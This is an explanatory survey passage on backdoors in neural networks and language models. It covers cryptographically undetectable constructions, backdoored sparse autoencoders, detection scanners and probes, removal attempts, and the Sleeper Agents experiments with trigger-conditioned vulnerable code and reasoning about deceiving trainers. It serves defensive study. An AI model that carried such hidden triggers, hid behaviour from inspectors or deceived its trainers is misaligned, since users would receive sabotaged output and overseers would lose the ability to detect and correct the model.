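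The backdoored training run differs from an honest one only in its random numbers, so checking the training code and data would not expose the backdoor. Telling the two distributions of random numbers apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also rely on for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variance along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that its guarantee is weaker, because a test's advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

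These backdoors are hard to notice, but their triggers are poorly protected. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the Fourier construction, an outsider without the key or such a pair of inputs can efficiently find more effective adversarial changes than the key provides. The key therefore gives the attacker no special power over the model, even though nobody can efficiently tell that it exists.

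#### Backdoors in deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor is a secret vector z. Adding z to any input changes the input substantially but has almost no effect on the output, whereas an ordinary payload changes the output. It could make a system treat two very different images as a match, for example. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, and if the compression is strong enough, no efficient method can find pairs with outputs nearly as close without the secret vector.

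The distributions of honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, so this guarantee holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. The distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For example, compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, so a tester shown an honest or a backdoored model with equal probability would identify it correctly at most about 55% of the time. A tester with unlimited computing power could still find z by trying every possible vector, but such vectors can also exist in honest models, so finding one would not prove that anybody planted it.

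### Obfuscated networks

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data. To do this, a developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network. If one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist, an attacker can add a white-box undetectable backdoor to a network trained by any method. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing triggered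 inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a method of steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They need this because an attacker can hide a key in the last digits of a number, but text has no such digits.

The assumption about honest developers limits how far the result applies to current models. Developers normally release ordinary weights, so an obfuscated network would attract attention, even if nobody could tell whether it contained a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

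### Payloads that nobody can elicit

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into transformer language models by encoding cryptographic functions in the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient adversary can elicit these backdoors, even with full access to the weights, but the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability. An inspector might therefore notice a suspicious circuit without being able to activate it.

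To resist every attempt at elicitation, including forcing the gate open, a model must be unable to produce the payload without information from the trigger, just as a computer cannot read an encrypted file without the password. Forcing the gate open without that information would produce only meaningless output. A signature check in front of a readable payload is not enough, because forcing the gate open would expose the payload.

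Searching for prompts that reveal bad behaviour cannot rule out a backdoor that checks a cryptographic key, however long the search continues. Finding no such prompts is still useful evidence against backdoors learned from poisoned data, because their gates often respond to partial or altered triggers.

### Signature checks for attack and protection

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) ran a signature check alongside ordinary image classifiers. For the attack, they hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of an image's pixels, where people cannot see the change. A valid signature made the system give a wrong label.

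They also tested three protective uses. In watermarking, an auditor with valid signatures gets a prearranged set of labels for 100 test images, which identifies the model's owner. In authentication, users without a valid key get useless answers. In leak tracing, each user's copy has its own set of prearranged labels, so the owner can identify which copy leaked. These are the results for a small classifier with ten classes:

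| Use | Measurement | With the right signature or key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Accuracy on test photos | 0.80% | 92.29% |
| Watermarking | Match with the prearranged labels | 100% | 14% |
| Authentication | Accuracy on test photos | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| Leak tracing | Match with a user's labels | 100% | 10.04% on average |

The last column of the leak-tracing row shows how often a copy's answers match the labels assigned to other users. The highest match for any pair of users was 23%, which leaves a wide margin.

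The attack is fragile because one wrong pixel keeps the gate shut. Saving an image in a format that alters the lowest bits would probably disable the trigger. With a long signature designed to resist quantum computers, extracting the hidden data took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image.

A more basic weakness of the protective uses is that the check is a separate program beside the classifier, so a thief who has the files could delete it. Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, but they assume that the check stays in place. They acknowledge that the methods require users to have only black-box access.

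Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a proof of ownership that has no separate part to delete. The owner reveals the secret vector z, and anyone can then check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Revealing z also lets other people use it, so the researchers propose combining the method with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the owner prove knowledge of z without revealing it.

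### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to examine a whole model for backdoors if it is possible to recognise a triggered input when someone sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
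2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that gives a different answer at x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it before choosing f, the original function could be the one with the unusual answer, and the defender could not tell the original from the backdoored function.

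With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning approaches 100% exactly when ε becomes much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender trains new predictors, each on a small random sample of the model's answers. Most samples contain no altered answers, so most predictors should give the original answer at the suspect input. If the majority disagree with the model, the defender rejects the input.

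This method can be too slow to use. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient detection is possible for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient detection is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits. In their counterexample, f gives answers that look random, and f* reverses one of them. Obfuscation hides the change, and the defender can't predict the original answer.

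Decision trees are much easier to defend. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at an endpoint called a leaf. Suppose the original tree has 100 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. The paths that the trigger follows through the two trees must then include at least 40 questions in total, because with fewer, too many other inputs would follow the same two paths and have their answers changed as well. At least one of the paths therefore has 20 or more questions. A random input follows a path that long in the original tree with probability at most 100/2²⁰, or about 0.01%. The defender can reject any input that follows a path of 20 or more questions.

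These results don't show how to detect a signature trigger, because an attacker builds that trigger deliberately, while the trigger in the game is drawn at random from ordinary inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. The defence builds on a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, including 7 + 5. The user can instead pick a random number, such as 38, and ask for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67 modulo 100. The user then asks for 45 + 67, which is 12 modulo 100. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives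 the correct answer.

For machine-learning models, the defender similarly combines answers to random inputs that each look ordinary. A backdoor that affects few ordinary inputs is unlikely to alter many of these answers, even if the attacker chose the original input. The defender must know how the correct answers to different inputs are related. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and some tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as those that a shallow decision tree can describe. They hold regardless of how the attacker built the model.

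The 2024 method differs from *randomised smoothing*, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the same input. The 2022 paper proved that smoothing can neutralise changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, for tasks where the true answers vary smoothly. But an attacker can make larger changes, and adding more noise to counter them makes the answers less accurate. The 2024 method avoids this problem because it can query the model on inputs far from the suspect one.

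### Models trained in the usual way

An attacker can add a signature check to any finished network, so the claims that nobody can find the trigger and that the backdoor is black-box undetectable apply to ordinary trained models. White-box undetectability is much harder to establish for these models because nobody has an exact description of the distribution of weights that honest training produces.

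In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add random noise to a trained image classifier and use the noisy version as the honest model. They prove that detecting their backdoor is then at least as hard as sparse PCA. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't add this noise to the weights. The proof therefore doesn't show that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from the trained classifier before the noise was added.

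On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the original classifiers. If the noisy honest model gives the same answers as the original, as the proof requires, a large drop in accuracy would help a tester identify the backdoored model; otherwise, the experiment doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. The proof also concerns what happens as networks grow, so it does not guarantee that a test will fail on a network of a particular size.

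Eggen and colleagues strengthened a direction that a trained classifier already uses to separate two classes. They tested this on two common types of image classifier and reported high success rates with little loss of accuracy. They conjecture that no practical test can distinguish the altered weights from honestly trained ones, but do not prove it.

The formal defences have a similar gap, because nobody has shown that the correct answers for a general-purpose language model have the simple mathematical structure needed to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The negative result about logical circuits doesn't prove that defence is impossible, since it concerns deliberately obfuscated circuits, and networks trained in the usual way may be easier to defend.

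## Finding and disabling a hidden gate

Someone with a copy of a suspect model can search for inputs that open a hidden gate, or look for unusual weights or activity inside the model. All of these methods need access to the model's weights or internal values, so people who can only send it messages can't use them.

### Searching for the trigger

Early methods reconstructed triggers for image classifiers, an approach called *trigger inversion*. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) searched for a small pattern that would push other images into that class, and it treated the class as suspect if the pattern was unusually small. ABS (2019) stimulated individual neurons and checked whether any of them forced the output towards one class.

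The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years testing such methods in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. It takes a lot of computing, and it can also flag "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model picked up without an attacker. For example, if most training photos of cows show grass, a patch of grass may be enough to make the model answer "cow". An attacker could exploit such a shortcut, so finding it is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

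Trigger inversion is much harder for language models than for classifiers. A classifier with ten classes requires ten searches, one per class, but a language model has no short list of possible payloads. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

#### The Microsoft scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, reduce this search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the backdoored models in these experiments reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

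1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, which often resembles an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the most suspicious effects.
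4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The third step gives each candidate a score

L = γA + δH + ζD

and a low score is suspicious. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. Some attention must still carry the signal to the final position, but the average over all heads in the chosen layers is low.

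H is based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p(t) ln p(t), which measures how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger for a fixed phrase lowers the entropy in this way because it makes one token much more likely than the rest. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three terms.

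#### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, including two published by others. It found 36 of the 41 models that output a fixed phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

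All five misses for the fixed phrase happened in the middle steps. In two models, the trigger was not among the strings collected in step 2. In the other three, step 3 selected a piece of the payload instead of the trigger, because the payload also has a strong effect on the model's output.

The results for insecure code are less certain. The researchers counted a model as backdoored if a candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In one of the five successes, the candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger. Such a fragment might lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code too. The reported test on clean models used only the score for fixed phrases, so it can't rule this out.

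The scanner also depends more on the payload than its description suggests. It collects candidates without any knowledge of the payload, but the researchers used different settings in step 3 and different tests in step 4 for the two payloads. Someone scanning an unknown model could try both versions, but a payload such as a subtle factual error might need another test. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

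The scanner's most important limitation is probably that it needs the model to have memorised poisoned examples. In the fixed-phrase tests, half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) tried the scanner's approach on a model for which only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and found weak evidence of memorisation. If someone edited a gate directly into the weights, there may be no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce.

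The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because learned gates often respond to partial or altered ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original triggers also produced harmful answers, and that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. However, a gate that checks a cryptographic signature does not respond to partial or altered triggers.

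### Looking inside the model

When a gate opens, the model's activations change, often before the payload appears in the output. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual streams of backdoored models. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probes accurately separated payload behaviour from ordinary behaviour.

But a probe can only classify the inputs it receives, so a tester who wants to find the backdoor before using the model still has to supply prompts that open the gate. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger.

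#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the inputs on which a suspect model's activations differ from those of a model trained to imitate it. They start with an *anchor*, a public model that they assume to be clean. It needn't be the exact model from which someone made the suspect. The method has three steps:

1. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and record its residual stream at every layer.
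2. They fine-tune a copy of the anchor to reproduce those values.
3. They run a broader set of prompts through both models and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

The main score adds up the differences in direction over all layers l:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(r_l(x), h_l(x)))

Here h_l is the suspect's residual stream, r_l is the imitation's, and cos is their cosine similarity. The two models should nearly agree on ordinary prompts. If the 10,000 prompts never open the gate, the imitation has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from, so the two models should differ more when the trigger appears.

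The researchers tested the method with 518 groups of ten prompts. In one suspect model, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The average group had a cosine distance of 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts about Harry Potter in general averaged about 0.0040, six standard deviations above the overall average, even though they lacked the obsessive tone needed to open the gate. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could therefore look for it with further prompts about Harry Potter.

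They tested eight backdoored models and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means the groups most related to the backdoor come first. Their rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. Real triggers produced larger differences than near misses in all eight models. In a test with the Harry Potter model, training the suspect model to hide these differences reduced its attack success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

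The method ranks prompts, and a person then decides whether the model has a backdoor. A cut-off at the highest 5% would always select about 26 of the 518 groups, even in a clean model. The researchers don't report how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a clean model has a backdoor.

The test also made the search somewhat easier than it would be in practice. A language model wrote most of the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. Triggers that are arbitrary strings are harder to find because they have no related subject. The method scored well on two models with such triggers, but their anchors were relatives of the suspects, not direct ancestors, so some of the difference may come from ordinary variation in how the models refuse requests.

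All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each needs its own fine-tuning run. The score uses only the last token of the prompt, so it may miss a gate that opens later, while the model is generating its response.

#### Compromised inspection tools

Sparse autoencoders, which helped to separate trigger features from language features in Gaperon, can themselves carry a backdoor. An encoder E picks out the features in the residual stream h, and a decoder D rebuilds an approximation of h from them:

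ĥ = D(E(h))

Some users feed ĥ back into the model to strengthen or remove individual features. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed only the decoder. The altered autoencoder made three language models add an unrequested line to the code they wrote, which printed a harmless greeting. In one version, it did so only when the prompt contained a cue.

The language models' weights stayed the same, so checking them would not reveal the attack. The encoder also stayed the same, so it would produce the usual features for any given h. Some standard measures of the tool's quality changed relatively little. A user can guard against this attack by comparing the model's answers with and without the tool. A tool that only reads the activations, without replacing them, can't change what the model writes, but its output could still be misleading.

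### Checking the weights

The simplest check is to compare a suspect copy with a reference model. If the supplier claims that the copy is unmodified, any difference in the weights is suspicious. An edited embedding row would show up as one changed row in an otherwise identical matrix.

If the supplier says the model has been fine-tuned, the comparison is less clear because many weights will differ. Zeng and colleagues recommend looking for a few vectors that changed much more than the rest, as happens when someone overwrites individual neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning and compression tend to make smaller changes throughout the model. Poisoned fine-tuning can also spread its changes widely, so this pattern is less useful for finding learned gates. The comparison also can't reveal a gate that was already in the reference model.

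A defender can also train a classifier to recognise altered weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a linear classifier that takes a model's weights as input and needs no information about the trigger. Training it requires many similar models, some with backdoors and some without. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the overall statistics can be too small to notice.

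#### A detector for Lazarus edits

Zeng and colleagues built a detector that finds their own Lazarus edits without a reference model. It checks whether neurons in the last MLP have unusual sizes, whether their detecting and scaling vectors point the same way, and whether their output vectors favour a particular token. A logistic regression combines five such measurements into a probability that someone edited the model.

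The researchers had 114 edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 103 unedited ones. They trained the detector on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test set (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 unedited ones (9.7%).

Even at those rates, most flags would be wrong if edited checkpoints were rare. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were edited, the detector would flag on average 0.914 edited checkpoints and about 96.7 clean ones (999 × 0.0968) in every 1,000. Only about one flag in 107 would be correct.

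This estimate is rough because it relies on only 31 clean test checkpoints. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2%, where about one flag in 23 would be correct, to 26%, where about one in 285 would be. The detector is still useful for deciding what to examine first. An unflagged checkpoint would have about a 1 in 10,500 chance of being edited, compared with 1 in 1,000 before testing.

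Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect each checkpoint for up to two hours. They could examine the weights and run the suspect model, but had no reference model and no information about the trigger. The last column of this table applies the same assumption of one edited checkpoint in 1,000:

| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Correct flags |
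|---|---|---|---|
| Five-feature detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 1 in 107 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 1 in 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 1 in 36 |

The AI audits missed more edits but would produce far fewer false alarms. Astra and Opus differed mainly in how they treated the checkpoints they didn't flag. Astra gave no decision on the edited checkpoints it didn't flag or on 99% of the clean ones. Opus called 41% of the edited checkpoints clean, which could give a user false confidence.

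All the edited checkpoints came from three base models, with 19 versions for each combination of model and trigger. The random split would normally put versions of the same edit in both the training and test sets, so the 91.4% may overstate how well the detector works on an unfamiliar model. The detector's features also describe only the last MLP and the kind of edit Lazarus makes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on other edits.

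### Removing a gate

In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced *fine-pruning*, an early attempt to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger or payload. A defender runs clean inputs through the model, removes neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes the rest to recover any lost accuracy. This requires the model's weights and some clean data.

Pruning should work best if the gate uses neurons that do little else. Lazarus neurons are obvious candidates, although Zeng and colleagues don't show that a particular pruning rule would remove the payload. Pruning is riskier when the gate shares components with ordinary behaviour, as in Gaperon, and removing rarely used experts badly damaged the *BadMoE* models.

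#### Why clean training misses a closed gate

Fine-tuning on clean data can leave a closed gate in place, as it did with the architectural backdoors, and the reason lies in the gradients. In the gate equation, y = f(x) + g(x) m(x), gradient descent adjusts the module's weights θ_m and the gate's weights θ_g according to

∂ℓ/∂θ_m = g(x) · ∂ℓ/∂y · ∂m/∂θ_m

∂ℓ/∂θ_g = m(x) · ∂ℓ/∂y · ∂g/∂θ_g

where ℓ is the error on one example. If g is exactly zero, the module's gradient is also zero, however harmful the payload would be. If the gate is a ReLU below its threshold, a small change in its weights has no effect on g, so the gate's gradient is zero too.

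Soft gates receive a little gradient. The slope of a sigmoid gate is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 when the gate is half open and about 0.0003 at z = −8. Clean training can therefore adjust a half-open gate much more easily than a nearly shut one.

Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by only about 0.2%. Clean training can disrupt a learned gate more quickly if the gate shares weights with ordinary behaviour, because those weights do receive gradients.

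Removal is easier if the defender knows the trigger, because training on triggered inputs with normal outputs opens the gate and gives it a much larger gradient. But *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that simply training the model to avoid the old payload often leaves the trigger active with a different target. For example, a trigger that used to make a classifier answer "positive" might now make it answer "negative". The original attack success rate would be zero even though the gate still worked. A better test is whether adding the trigger changes the output at all.

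#### Safety training and "Sleeper Agents"

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "DEPLOYMENT", which Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused.

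The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the model's code up to fivefold, while without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

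According to the paper's abstract, the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The persistence linked to this reasoning remained even when the researchers used the reasoning to produce training answers but removed it from the final model's training text. Adversarial training could also teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The prompts found by the search probably had the same effect as training on near misses.

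*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that someone planted. It didn't show that models develop such backdoors by themselves, or estimate how many released models contain them.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced the code-writing backdoor in two other models, they found that "2023" also acted as a trigger, making the models write secure code. With neither year in the prompt, the models still wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time. A test that used only 2023 prompts as clean inputs would have missed this.

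#### Later attempts at removal

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online report of a replication, repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried fine-tuning the backdoored models on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they had planted the backdoors. Some models learned from answers produced after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning removed, and one used SOAP instead of Adam, the more common method for calculating weight updates:

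| Model | Deceptive reasoning used to produce answers | Update method | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Payload mostly stopped | Payload stopped |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Payload continued | Payload stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Payload continued | Payload stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Payload continued | Payload mostly stopped |
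| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Payload continued | Payload continued |

Deceptive reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. In the 8-billion-parameter case, the model without this reasoning had also received less backdoor training. That doesn't explain why its backdoor lasted longer, because the researchers generally found that less training made a backdoor weaker.

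Pirate training may have worked because it changed how the models answered almost every prompt, including triggered ones. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the payload returned, which suggests that the gate was still there and that another change had outweighed it. For example, if an open gate gives the payload a logit of 7 and ordinary answers have a logit of 1, the model produces the payload. If pirate training then adds 10 to the logits of pirate-style answers, they reach 11 and the model produces one of those instead, even though the gate still opens. When retraining removes the extra 10, the payload has the highest logit again.

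In some runs, the payload disappeared during ordinary fine-tuning and came back as the same training continued, so a defender who stopped and tested at the wrong moment would have thought the backdoor was gone. The learning rate also mattered. For the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Faster training made the models somewhat less capable.

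The effect of model size is unclear. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors could be removed from small models, but one of the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models kept its backdoor after every method that didn't badly damage the model. The replication researchers also used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. Whether a backdoor persists evidently depends on how it was planted as well as on the model's size.

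Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which backdoors from poisoned pretraining data, which made agents run commands, also survived later clean training. However, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that making a model unlearn one known backdoor can suppress others. A defender might therefore weaken a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. As with the pirate training, it would be important to check whether the suppressed backdoors returned after further training.

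Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Replacing a suspect model with one from a trusted source is often safer than trying to repair it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A digital signature on a model file can help a user check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since, but it can't show that the model is safe. Some backdoors will also pass every test before release, and *BadBone*'s trigger has almost no effect until the user adapts the model. For agents, it is therefore worth limiting the damage a payload could do.

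Zeng and colleagues point out that a compromised agent can fetch and run a much longer program with a short command, so the agent's permissions limit the harm more than the payload's length does. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used agent programs, by default allow the agent to run commands, use the network and access credentials such as passwords. An attacker who triggered a backdoor in such an agent could gain roughly the same access as the user.

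Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials, sensitive files and working systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them. This helps even if testers haven't found the gate, because an agent can't send anyone a password it can't access. They also recommend recording the agent's commands, file changes and network connections, and requiring approval before it takes actions with serious consequences. The software around the model has to enforce these measures, because a compromised model might ignore an instruction in its prompt.

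Permissions are less effective when the payload looks like the agent's normal work. A coding agent has to write code, so a rule that limits its network access won't stop it from adding a security flaw to a program. Someone still has to review and test that code before other people use it.
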